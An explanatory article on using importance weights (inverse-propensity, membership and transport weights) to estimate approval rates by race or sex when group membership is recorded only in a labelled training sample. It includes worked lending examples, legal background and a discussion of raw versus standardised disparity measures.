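# Importance weighting to estimate outcome rates by protected group when group membership is recorded only in training data

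## What is being estimated, and why is group membership missing?

Importance weighting uses one set of records to estimate an average over a different set, by counting some records more heavily than others. Fairness auditors can use it to compare groups of people when they don't know who belongs to which group. Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to decide on personal loans. A few years ago it ran a research project in which 4,000 applicants stated their race. Another 50,000 people have applied since then, and for them the lender has income, credit history, address and its own decision, but not race. It wants to know how often it approves applicants of each race.

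A denotes the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination, and A = a means that a person belongs to group a. X denotes the covariates, the other features on the record. Y is the outcome, a yes-or-no result coded as 1 or 0. It may be an event (the borrower repaid) or a decision (a loan officer approved the application). A decision made by the model under audit is written Ŷ instead.

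The distinction between Y and Ŷ matters in practice. If the lender kept the covariates from its research project, it can run this year's model on those old records to see what the model would have decided (Ŷ) for people whose race it knows. It can't do the same for repayment (Y), which it observes only for people who received a loan.

"Training data" here means the records that include A, which are the lender's 4,000 records. "Deployment data" means the later records, which come from the population where the model is in use and don't include A.

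### The target

The lender is after P(Y=1 | A=a), the probability of the outcome among members of group a. This is the group-conditional outcome probability, and it describes the members of the group as they are, with whatever incomes and credit histories they happen to have. The difference between two groups is the demographic disparity, which Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, define as

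δ = P(Y=1 | A=a) − P(Y=1 | A=b).

By their convention, a is the advantaged group, so a positive δ means group b gets the favourable outcome less often. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) uses the same formula with Ŷ in place of Y. It also studies gaps between groups among people who share a true outcome, such as the difference in approval rates among applicants who would have repaid.

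When A is on the record, none of this takes any cleverness. The estimate for group a is the number of approved members divided by the number of members:

(number of records with A = a and Y = 1) / (number of records with A = a).

Suppose the lender approved 2,100 of the 3,000 research applicants in group a and 550 of the 1,000 in group b. The approval rates are 70% and 55%, so δ is 15 percentage points. The usual formula for the difference of two proportions gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points. This difference between two group averages, whose error shrinks as the sample grows, is the baseline for judging more elaborate estimators.

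The 15-point difference could arise because the lender treats similar applicants differently or because members of group b have lower incomes on average. The measure does not distinguish between these causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it has flaws but use it because it is simple and common. An auditor who wants to hold income fixed needs to estimate a different quantity, using different weights.

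The calculation cannot be done for this year's 50,000 applicants because nobody can count the records with A = a. Reusing the old rates is unsafe because the applicants and the model may have changed since the research project.

### Why the attribute is missing

In the United States, the first reason is legal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask applicants for their race, sex, colour, religion or national origin, with some exceptions. The largest is home lending, where creditors must ask, for monitoring purposes. Kallus and colleagues list credit cards, car loans and student loans among the products for which creditors may not ask. Researchers often test methods for estimating disparity without race on mortgages because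 the true answer is available there for comparison.

Another exception lets a creditor ask about race or sex for a self-test, in which it checks its own compliance with the Act. The creditor must tell applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. The lender's research project would have to fit within this exception or a similar one.

Small-business credit has its own data-collection rules, which the CFPB narrowed on 1 May 2026. The final rule excludes merchant cash advances, small loans and agricultural loans, and lenders still covered have until 1 January 2028 to comply (CFPB, 2026).

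Regulation B changed more fundamentally on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a policy that unintentionally harms one group more than another. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes aimed at particular groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date.

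On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in the federal court in Massachusetts to challenge the change. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, on behalf of one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such case.

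The bureau's summary lists no change to the ban on asking about race, and the plaintiffs do not attack that ban. Whoever wins, a car lender still won't know the race of most of its applicants. The dispute is over the legal weight of a measured gap, but disparate impact was never the only reason to measure one. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites federal examination guidelines under which examiners should consider surrogate methods for race and sex when they look for signs of disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination.

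European law restricts the use of sensitive personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article allows providers of high-risk AI systems to "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act's earlier permission, Article 10(5), covered only those providers. Article 4a extends it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but the extension does not require them to look for bias. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do include examining data for bias. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

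The special categories, defined alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. They do not include sex or age, so an auditor who wants approval rates for men and women does not need this permission.

Two of the conditions in Article 4a matter for statistical work. The first requires an organisation to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. This is one way an organisation can end up with the sensitive attribute recorded in its training data but not in its deployment data. The second allows an organisation to process sensitive data only if using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. This arguably makes the methods described here legally relevant, since an organisation that can get a good estimate without new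 sensitive data will find it harder to argue that it needs such data.

The law is only one reason group membership is missing. Kallus and colleagues report that health plans lack race and ethnicity for most of their members because collection is expensive and because people fear discrimination if they answer. Their source dates from 2011, so the problem may be larger or smaller now. Chen and colleagues add that health plans could ask new members for the information but could not obtain it for existing ones.

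Voluntary surveys do not fill the gap either. LinkedIn invites its members to report their race in one, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of members in the United States have done so. The main problem is that people who choose to answer may differ from people who don't. The low response rate matters less, since 6% of a very large membership is still a lot of people. Similarly, if the lender's 4,000 were volunteers, their approval rates may not match those of all applicants, even in the year of the project.

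### Predicting membership

If A is missing but X is not, the lender can ask how likely it is that someone with these covariates belongs to group a. This probability is the propensity:

π_a(x) = P(A=a | X=x).

Nothing about estimating it is exotic. It is an ordinary classification problem with A as the label, and logistic regression will do. For two groups the model is

π_a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ))),

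where x₁ to xₖ are the covariates and the β's are coefficients. The lender chooses the coefficients that best fit its 4,000 labelled records, then feeds in the covariates of the other 50,000 and gets a probability for each. With more than two groups, the multinomial version of the same model gives every person a set of probabilities that add up to one. More flexible classifiers are fine too, as long as their probabilities can be trusted.

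The lender needs a calibrated model, meaning that among people to whom it gives a 0.3 probability of belonging to the group, about 30% should belong to it. The model does not have to guess each person's group correctly. In a district where 30% of applicants belong to group b and no covariate distinguishes them from their neighbours, the most accurate classifier assigns everyone to group a. It is right 70% of the time but never identifies a member of group b. A probability of 0.3 is still exactly right for each of these applicants, and the weights are calculated from that probability.

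Many organisations have no labelled sample of their own and borrow the probabilities from census data. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which predicts race from surname and address. It came out of research on health-care disparities in 2008 and 2009. The CFPB later used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Features that serve to predict A in this way go by the name of proxies, written Z. Here Z consists of a surname s and a location g, and Bayes' rule gives

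P(A=a | s, g) = P(A=a) · P(s | A=a) · P(g | A=a) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

The three factors are the group's share of the population, the share of the group with that surname, and the share of the group living in that place. Multiplying the last two assumes that surname and location are independent within a racial group. A surname concentrated in one immigrant neighbourhood would violate this assumption.

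In a made-up example, group a is 70% of the population and group b is 30%. An applicant's surname belongs to 2 in every 1,000 members of group a and 6 in every 1,000 members of group b. The surname alone gives 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0014 for a and 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.0018 for b, so the probability of group b rises from 0.30 to 0.0018 / 0.0032, or about 0.56. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of group a and 4 in every 10,000 members of group b. Including the neighbourhood changes the products to 0.00000014 and 0.00000072, and the probability of group b rises to 0.72 / 0.86, or about 0.84. Together, the two weak clues are fairly strong evidence for group b, although about one in six such applicants belongs to group a.

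The clues to group membership are often weak. Kallus and colleagues illustrate the method with a person called Jones in the San Francisco ZIP code 94122, who has a 47% probability of being white and a 31% probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

BISG and the lender's logistic regression both estimate the probability of group membership, but the lender is in a better position than most users of BISG because its research sample holds race and outcome on the same record. A lender with only census tables has race and proxies in one dataset and outcomes and proxies in another, and Kallus and colleagues prove that the two datasets together do not, in general, determine the disparity. Estimates that rely on BISG can be too high or too low, for reasons that depend on how the analyst uses the probabilities.

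### Weighting one population to describe another

Suppose a county has two towns, Northtown with 80,000 adults and Southtown with 20,000, and a pollster interviews 500 people in each. In Northtown, 60% want a new library, compared with 30% in Southtown. The plain average over the 1,000 interviews is 45%, which is too low for the county because Southtown has half of the interviews but only a fifth of the adults.

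We can correct the estimate by weighting each interview by the town's share of the population divided by the town's share of the sample. The weight is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for Northtown and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for Southtown. The 300 supporters in Northtown now count as 480, and the 150 in Southtown count as 60. The weights add up to 1,000, so the estimate is 540 / 1,000, or 54%, which is correct for the county.

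The general rule has the same shape. Let p(x) be the share of people with covariates x in the population of interest, and q(x) their share in the sample. The importance weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the average of w(X)·Y over the sample estimates the average of Y over the population. The reason is that q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x): the sampling share cancels and the population share takes its place.

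The cancellation requires two conditions. First, the sample must include people with every value of x found in the population, since no weight can recover Southtown's opinion if the pollster surveyed nobody there. Second, people with the same x must have the same average outcome in the sample as in the population. If the pollster reached only library-goers in Southtown, and their opinions differed from other residents', a weight of 0.4 would correct Southtown's share of the sample but not its average opinion.

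Survey statisticians developed this method long before algorithm audits existed. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) showed that when people have unequal chances of selection, you can estimate a population total by dividing each sampled person's value by that person's chance of selection and adding up the results. A Northtown adult had a chance of 500 in 80,000, or 1 in 160, and so represents 160 people. A Southtown adult represents 40. The estimated number of supporters is 300 × 160 + 150 × 40 = 54,000 out of 100,000, the same 54% as before.

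The pollster knew those chances because the pollster had set them. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) studied the effects of treatments outside randomised experiments, where nobody had set the chances of receiving treatment. They defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates. Their central result was that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of covariates. An analyst can therefore use this one number instead of a long list of features to make the two groups comparable. If the score is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from data.

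The audit setting uses the same method, with membership in group a in place of the treatment. This works even though race is not assigned as a drug is, because calculating the weights requires only a conditional probability. The rate within a group is descriptive, so estimating it involves no claim about what race causes.

Unlike the pollster's exact weights, the lender's weights depend on a fitted model, so any error in the model carries over into the estimated approval rates. Osoba and colleagues had a similar problem at LinkedIn when they tried using propensity scores to correct for who had chosen to answer the survey. The corrected estimates had the right sign, but their size was hard to calibrate. Each new AI system would also have needed its own recalibration, and the team dropped the approach in favour of one built on BISG.

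The lender must also choose which population to match. The pollster had no such choice, because the poll was about the county. The lender can reweight group b to match either this year's members of group b or this year's applicants as a whole, and the two choices generally lead to different approval rates.

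## Which weights answer which question?

Chen and colleagues give a made-up example in which the choice of weights determines which group appears worse off. A lender has 200 applicants, half from a high-income neighbourhood and half from a low-income one. Group a makes up 70% of the applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 30% in the low-income one, and the rest belong to group b. The lender has an affirmative action policy, so within each neighbourhood it approves group b at a higher rate than group a.

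| Neighbourhood | Approved in group a | Approved in group b | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 (73%) |
| Low income | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| Both | 55 of 100 (55%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Group a's approval rate is 10 points lower in each neighbourhood but 10 points higher overall, because most of its members live where approvals are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

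The overall figures of 55% and 45% are the group-conditional outcome probabilities, or raw rates for short. We know everyone's group in this example, so we can calculate these rates without weights and compare each weighted estimate with the right answer. The only covariate X is the neighbourhood, so the propensity π_a is 0.7 in the high-income neighbourhood and 0.3 in the low-income one, and P(A=a) is 0.5. Chen and colleagues report the true gap of +10 points but not the weighted results below, which follow from the same counts.

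### Inverse-propensity weights

An inverse-propensity weight is 1/π_a(x), and it goes only to people known to belong to group a. To write the weighted average as a formula, let 1(A=a) equal 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else, and let E stand for an average over the population. The quantity is

E[ Y · 1(A=a) / π_a(X) ].

To see what this equals, average first among people who share the same X, and then average the results over all values of X. People with the same X have the same propensity, so it can stay outside the inner average:

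= E[ E( Y · 1(A=a) | X ) / π_a(X) ].

The product Y · 1(A=a) is 1 only for someone who belongs to group a and also has the outcome. Its average at a given X is therefore the share of people there who belong to group a, times the outcome rate among them:

= E[ π_a(X) · P(Y=1 | A=a, X) / π_a(X) ].

The propensities cancel, which leaves

= E[ P(Y=1 | A=a, X) ].   (1)

This is the standardised outcome probability. It averages group a's approval rate at each value of X over the distribution of X in the whole population, including people outside the group.

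In the example, the 49 approved members of group a in the high-income neighbourhood count as 49 / 0.7 = 70 approvals, and the 6 in the low-income neighbourhood count as 6 / 0.3 = 20. That makes 90 approvals among 200 people, or 45%. For group b the figures are 24 / 0.3 = 80 and 21 / 0.7 = 30, which makes 110 out of 200, or 55%. The gap is −10 points, the opposite of the raw gap.

The raw rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the average of Y · 1(A=a) divided by the constant P(A=a). This formula also averages outcomes over members of group a, but it divides by π_a(X) instead, which gives extra weight to members who live where the group is rare.

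The cancellation requires overlap, meaning that π_a(x) must be above zero for every x in the population. Hernán and Robins prove the identity in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) and note that the proof "makes no reference to counterfactuals". Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, call this non-causal use a controlled descriptive comparison. It needs overlap, but not the assumption that the analyst has measured every confounder.

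The proof also requires A to be discrete, which race and sex are. An auditor who treats age as continuous can't use these weights directly, but could group applicants into age bands.

### Membership weights

The lender's 50,000 recent applicants have no recorded race, so 1(A=a) in the formula is unknown for them. A natural substitute is π_a(x), the probability that an applicant belongs to group a, so someone with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a member. Dividing this probability by the group's overall share gives the membership weight, π_a(x)/P(A=a).

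To see when this works, start with the true raw rate:

P(Y=1 | A=a) = E[ Y · 1(A=a) ] / P(A=a) = E[ E( Y · 1(A=a) | X ) ] / P(A=a).

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Applied among people with the same X, this gives

E( Y · 1(A=a) | X ) = P(Y=1 | X) · π_a(X) + Cov( 1(A=a), Y | X ).

The covariance is positive where members of group a have the outcome more often than other people with the same X, and negative where they have it less often. Membership weighting captures only the first term on the right, because

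E[ Y · π_a(X) ] / P(A=a) = E[ P(Y=1 | X) · π_a(X) ] / P(A=a).

Subtracting the covariance term from the true rate therefore gives

E[ Y · π_a(X) / P(A=a) ] = P(Y=1 | A=a) − E[ Cov( 1(A=a), Y | X ) ] / P(A=a).   (2)

Chen and colleagues prove this result with proxies Z in place of X. The membership weights recover the raw rate if and only if the covariance averages to zero.

In the example, the weight for group a is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 in the high-income neighbourhood and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 in the low-income one. Every applicant in a neighbourhood gets its weight, whatever their group. The 73 approvals in the high-income neighbourhood count as 102.2 and the 27 in the low-income one as 16.2, for a total of 118.4 out of 200, or 59.2%. For group b the two weights are swapped, and the total is 73 × 0.6 + 27 × 1.4 = 81.6 out of 200, or 40.8%. The estimated gap is +18.4 points, almost twice the true gap.

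Identity (2) explains the error. With two groups, the covariance at a given x is π_a(x) · (1 − π_a(x)) times the gap between the groups there. In both neighbourhoods this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Dividing by 0.5 and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 percentage points for group a, so its estimated rate is 59.2% instead of the true 55%. Group b's error is the same size in the other direction.

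The condition concerns only the average covariance, so errors in different places can cancel. Suppose the lender favoured group b by 10 points in one neighbourhood and group a by 10 points in the other. The covariances would be −0.021 and +0.021, and membership weights would give the right raw rates even though the lender treated the groups differently in both neighbourhoods. An auditor could hardly rely on errors cancelling like this. Analysts usually justify the weights by assuming that Y and A are independent given X, which makes every covariance zero. Fisher and colleagues consider this assumption unsound in most fair-lending work that uses surname and address as proxies, because race is related to approval through economic differences that those proxies don't fully capture.

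When the assumption fails in a consistent direction, the estimate is biased in a consistent direction. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that if one of two groups has the higher approval rate at every value of the covariates, membership weighting understates its overall lead over the other. In the example, group b has the higher rate in both neighbourhoods, so the estimate is too favourable to group a.

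Two practical points can catch out someone who implements these weights. The first is that P(A=a) is also unknown for this year's applicants. The usual solution is to divide the weighted outcomes by the sum of the propensities, which gives the normalised estimator:

(sum of π_a(x) · Y) / (sum of π_a(x)).

Chen and colleagues' printed definition of this estimator uses the probability of group a for both groups, which would make every gap zero. This is evidently a misprint, and their theorem applies to the version above.

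The other mistake is to apply inverse-propensity weights to records of unknown group, which gives the largest weights to the people least likely to belong to group a. If the auditor weights all 200 applicants by 1/π_a(x) and normalises, the estimate for group a is (73/0.7 + 27/0.3) / (100/0.7 + 100/0.3), or 40.8%, although the raw rate is 55%.

### Why the sign flips

Each of the three estimates combines a set of approval rates with a mix of neighbourhoods.

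| Estimate | Approval rates | Neighbourhood mix | Group a | Group b | Gap (a minus b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | The group's own | The group's own | 55% | 45% | +10 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | The group's own | Everyone's | 45% | 55% | −10 |
| Membership weights | Everyone's | The group's own | 59.2% | 40.8% | +18.4 |

For both groups, the approval rate is 50 percentage points higher in the high-income neighbourhood. 70% of group a lives there, compared with 30% of group b, so location raises group a's approval rate relative to group b's by 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. The affirmative action policy reduces this gap by 10 points, leaving the raw gap of +10. Inverse-propensity weights give both groups the same mix of neighbourhoods, which removes the 20 points due to location and leaves only the −10 due to the policy.

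Membership weights do roughly the reverse. They keep the difference in location but apply the same pooled approval rates, 73% and 27%, to both groups. Those rates are 46 points apart, so the estimated gap is 0.4 × 46 = 18.4 points. The policy's benefit to group b no longer appears as a difference between groups, because neighbours are assigned the same approval rate whichever group they belong to. Chen and colleagues also calculate that if an auditor labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as group a and everyone else as group b, the estimated gap is the full 46-point difference between the neighbourhoods.

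The 18.4 points are the gap we would see if the lender kept each neighbourhood's overall approval rate but stopped distinguishing between groups within it. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025) aim to estimate this kind of quantity in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*. They want to know whether decisions based only on X would still give two groups different average rates, so averaging a rule common to both groups is right for their purpose. An auditor who wants to know what a lender actually did needs the raw gap instead.

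### Transport weights

Inverse-propensity and membership weights both change how much each person in a population counts. Transport weights instead adapt an estimate from one population to another. They weight each training record by the density of its x in the deployment population divided by the density of that x in the training population. The pollster's weights for Northtown and Southtown are calculated the same way.

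The lender can then take a weighted average of Y over the research applicants in group a, dividing by the sum of their weights. This estimates group a's raw rate in the deployment population, provided that, among people with the same X, the mix of groups and each group's outcome rate are the same in both populations. Dividing each transport weight by π_a(x) would instead give a standardised rate for the deployment population.

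| Weight | Records used | Must A be known? | Target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity, 1/π_a(x) | Members of group a | Yes | Standardised outcome probability | Overlap: π_a(x) is above zero wherever the population has people |
| Membership, π_a(x)/P(A=a) | Everyone | No | P(Y=1 given A=a) | The covariance of A and Y at the same X averages to zero |
| Transport, deployment density / training density | Members of group a in the training data | Yes, in the training data | P(Y=1 given A=a) in the deployment population | A and Y are related to X in the same way in both populations, and the training data include every x found in deployment |

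The table applies when the true weights are known. If the membership weights are estimated, the propensities must be correct for the deployment records, even though the lender learned them from the training data.

Adding a covariate to X changes the target under inverse-propensity weights but not under membership weights. With membership weights, the extra covariate changes how well the lender can predict group membership and how large the covariance is, but the target is still the raw rate. With inverse-propensity weights, a rate standardised for income is a different quantity from a rate standardised for income and address, even in an unlimited sample with perfect propensities.

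### When the outcome is the model's own decision

Many audits concern a model that doesn't take race or sex as an input, so its decision is a function of the covariates alone, Ŷ = f(X). This makes one weighting method much more useful and can make another useless.

Another example from Chen and colleagues shows both effects. The neighbourhoods have the same 70–30 and 30–70 mix as before, but the lender approves every applicant from the high-income neighbourhood and none from the low-income one. The raw rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points.

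Inverse-propensity weights based on neighbourhood give 50% for both groups and a gap of zero. Because x determines the decision, P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, X=x) equals f(x) for every group. Identity (1) then averages f(X) over the whole population for each group, which always gives the model's overall approval rate, and the lender could have calculated that without knowing anyone's race.

The standardised gap is therefore zero because the auditor adjusts for every input to the model, and it would be zero even if the lender had drawn its neighbourhood boundary specifically to exclude group b. If an auditor does find a gap after this adjustment, it must come from chance, faulty propensities or a lack of overlap.

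Adjusting for only some of the inputs avoids this problem. If a model uses income and address, comparing rates standardised for income alone can show whether using address leads to worse outcomes for one group than for another with similar incomes.

If Ŷ is fixed once X is known, it can't vary with group membership among people with the same X. Every covariance in identity (2) is then zero, so the membership weights recover the 70% and 30% exactly. As Rudoler and colleagues point out, an outcome can be independent of group membership given X and still leave a large gap between groups, because X differs between the groups.

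The proxies have to include all of the model's inputs, or at least enough to determine its decision. Chen and colleagues state this condition, and McCartan and colleagues make the same point about probabilities from BISG. Standard BISG uses only surname and address. If the model also uses income, and income differs by race among people with the same surname and address, the covariance is no longer zero. The lender with 4,000 labelled records can remove the bias in identity (2) by fitting its propensity model to every input the credit model uses. The rates would still be wrong if the propensities were badly calibrated or if the mix of applicants had changed since the research project.

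The result doesn't cover final decisions when a loan officer can override the model, because those decisions depend on things outside X, and perhaps on the applicant's race. It doesn't cover repayment either, which also isn't a function of X. An auditor who wants approval rates among applicants who would have repaid can't rely on the model's inputs alone to remove the bias, because group membership may be related to repayment among people with the same X.

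### Raw or standardised?

The raw rate is the right one for describing how members of a group fare, because it includes every source of a gap between groups, justifiable or not. A standardised rate leaves out differences that come from the covariates in X, so defending it requires defending the choice of X.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* to show how adjusting for a variable can hide discrimination. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. An analyst who adjusted for education would have compared employees with diplomas only to each other and missed most of the rule's effect. Adjusting for neighbourhood would similarly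 hide redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues call this mistake included-variable bias.

But a raw gap can also mislead, since it doesn't separate unequal treatment from differences between the applicants. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives admission rates of 44% for men and 34% for women. Within departments, the rates did not differ significantly between the sexes, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). Adjusting for department shows that the departments' own decisions did not produce most of the gap, but it can't show whether the university should have offered more places in the subjects women applied for.

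A raw gap of zero is also inconclusive. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the auditors looked at separate stages and sectors, they found five disparities, including salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. Splitting the data makes chance findings more likely, but one of the five, a difference in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, had a p-value below 0.001.

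Makhlouf and colleagues construct an example where standardising reveals a gap like this. An automated system decides which teachers to fire, and may be unfair to those assigned classes with low starting scores. It fires 5.8% of them and 5.8% of teachers whose classes start with high scores. The rates become 13% and 4.4% when standardised for whether the school is in a rich or poor area. In rich areas, the system fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes but only 6.75% of the others. Few low-scoring classes are in rich areas, so the 25% rate has little effect on the raw rate for their teachers.

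The same example shows that an auditor has to choose both a set of covariates and a standard population. The gap of about 8.6 points uses the mix of schools for all teachers. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, instead reweight one group to match the covariates of the other, multiplying each member's weight by the odds of belonging to the other group. Makhlouf and colleagues don't calculate the gap this way, but their numbers imply 2.9 points with the mix of schools for low-scoring classes and 14.4 points with the mix for high-scoring ones. In the two-neighbourhood example, the choice of population makes no difference because the gap is 10 points in both neighbourhoods.

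The mathematics doesn't determine which covariates belong in X. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls the acceptable ones "allowable" and treats the choice as a value judgement about equity. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) similarly argues that the justification for fairness measures that condition on other variables must come from outside the formula, for example from law or knowledge of the field.

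In health research, the US Institute of Medicine defines a disparity in care as a difference that health status and patients' preferences don't justify, so an analyst should adjust for health but leave in differences that come from income or insurance. Li and Li apply this definition to medical spending by 9,830 white and 1,446 Asian adults in a 2009 survey. White adults spent $2,764 more on average before adjustment, and $2,167 more after inverse-propensity weighting for health and demographic variables such as age and marital status. The drop is weak evidence about how much of the gap health explains, because the second figure has a standard error of $1,046 and the weighting didn't make the two groups' health comparable. Health is also correlated with income, so adjusting for health can remove some of the income difference that should be left in, and Li and Li need a further correction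 to restore it.

For lending, a promising compromise is to adjust only for risk. Jung and colleagues use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then compare decisions across groups for people with similar risk. A covariate such as address then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the risk, which the decision-maker is entitled to consider. They tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, where the relevant risk was that the person carried a weapon. Police searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and the gaps were substantially larger than in a regression that adjusted for every covariate. A lender could adjust for the estimated probability of repayment in the same way. However, it observes repayment only for the people it approved, and relevant information missing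 from its records could still distort the comparison.

A sensible audit of the lender would report the raw rates first, then rates standardised for a short list of defensible covariates. It should not adjust for everything in the credit model, because the difference between groups would then be zero regardless of the data.

The two kinds of rate also need different data. With good enough proxies, the lender can estimate raw rates from this year's 50,000 applicants without knowing anyone's race. It can't estimate standardised rates for repayment or a loan officer's decisions this way, because they depend on how outcomes differ between groups among people with the same X. Unlabelled records contain no information about that difference, so the lender has to use the 4,000 applicants who stated their race.

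## How are inverse-propensity weights built and used?

Suppose the lender wants to use its 4,000 research records to estimate group b's approval rate, standardised for income and existing debt.

### The procedure

1. Choose the covariates X to adjust for, here income and debt.
2. Split the 4,000 records at random into five parts, or folds, of 800.
3. For each fold, fit a model of π_b(x) to the other 3,200 records and use it to predict a propensity for each of the 800. A hat marks the estimate: π̂_b(x).
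4. Give every known member of group b the weight 1/π̂_b(x).
5. Add up the weights of the members whom the lender approved, and divide by the sum of all the members' weights.

In symbols, with both sums running over the members of group b, the estimate is

(sum of Y / π̂_b(x)) / (sum of 1 / π̂_b(x)).

With two groups, one model is enough, because the propensity for group a is 1 − π̂_b(x).

The division in step 5 is the normalisation. The weights should add up to about 4,000, since the members of group b stand in for all the applicants. If the estimated propensities are a little too low, the weights might add up to 4,400. Dividing by 4,000 would then give a lender that approved everyone an approval rate of 110%, while dividing by 4,400 gives the correct rate of 100%.

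Predicting out of fold, as in step 3, guards against a model that memorises its data. For example, a decision tree that splits until every branch holds one person gives each member of group b a propensity of 1 when it predicts for the people it was fitted to. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate is the raw rate of 55%, with no warning that the adjustment has failed. When the same tree is applied to new people, it predicts 0 for some members of group b, and the resulting division by zero makes the problem obvious. For logistic regression with two covariates and 3,200 records, the precaution makes little difference.

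Step 1 takes the most judgement. Qureshi and colleagues consider only variables strongly correlated with both the group and the decision, and leave the final selection to an expert in the field. They then drop proxies for the group, such as any variable whose correlation with it exceeds 95%. They also warn against using many covariates, or many squares and products of covariates, because the fitted propensities can then reach exactly 0 or 1.

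These rules help shorten a list of covariates, but they can't distinguish a legitimate covariate from a pretext. The diploma in *Griggs*, for example, was correlated with both race and promotion. The 95% rule also tests one variable at a time, so it misses features that reveal race only in combination.

The margin of error has to account for the lender having estimated the weights. In simulations in *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (Linden, 2026), standard errors that treated the weights as known were too small for some estimators and too large for others. One remedy is the bootstrap. The lender draws 4,000 records with replacement from the original 4,000, repeats the whole procedure, including fitting the propensity model, and measures how much the estimate varies over several hundred such draws. Copies of the same record should go into the same fold,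 because otherwise the model makes predictions for people who were in its training data.

### Why a better classifier can give worse weights

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of belonging to a group are a weighted sum of the covariates. If group b has unusually many applicants with very low incomes and unusually many with very high ones, a linear function of income can't fit that pattern, and the weighted incomes of group b won't match those of all applicants. Boosted trees and neural networks can fit such patterns. Accuracy in predicting race is the wrong criterion for choosing among models.

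If 200 of 1,000 applicants with the same income and debt belong to group b, each member has a propensity of 0.2 and a weight of 5. Suppose that adding preferred language to the model splits the applicants into two halves, one with 190 members of group b and the other with 10. The propensities become 0.38 and 0.02, and the weights become about 2.6 and 50. The model now predicts race better, but ten people carry half of the total weight in the estimate. If language has nothing to do with approval, the standardised rate is the same as before.

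A perfect classifier would give every member of group b a propensity of 1 and everyone else a propensity of 0. Overlap then fails completely, because no member of group b resembles the people the group is supposed to represent. With membership weights, by contrast, the better the lender can predict race, the smaller the covariance that biases them can be.

Ogura and Takeda (2020) encountered this problem in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, using simulated data with a known amount of discrimination. They compared the inverse-propensity estimate of the gap with the raw gap and with stratification, which sorts people into a few bands by propensity and compares the groups within each band. The figures are squared errors, so lower is better.

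| Simulated data | Raw gap | Stratification | Inverse-propensity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group is 80% of the data | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Few covariates | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariates nearly reveal the group | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

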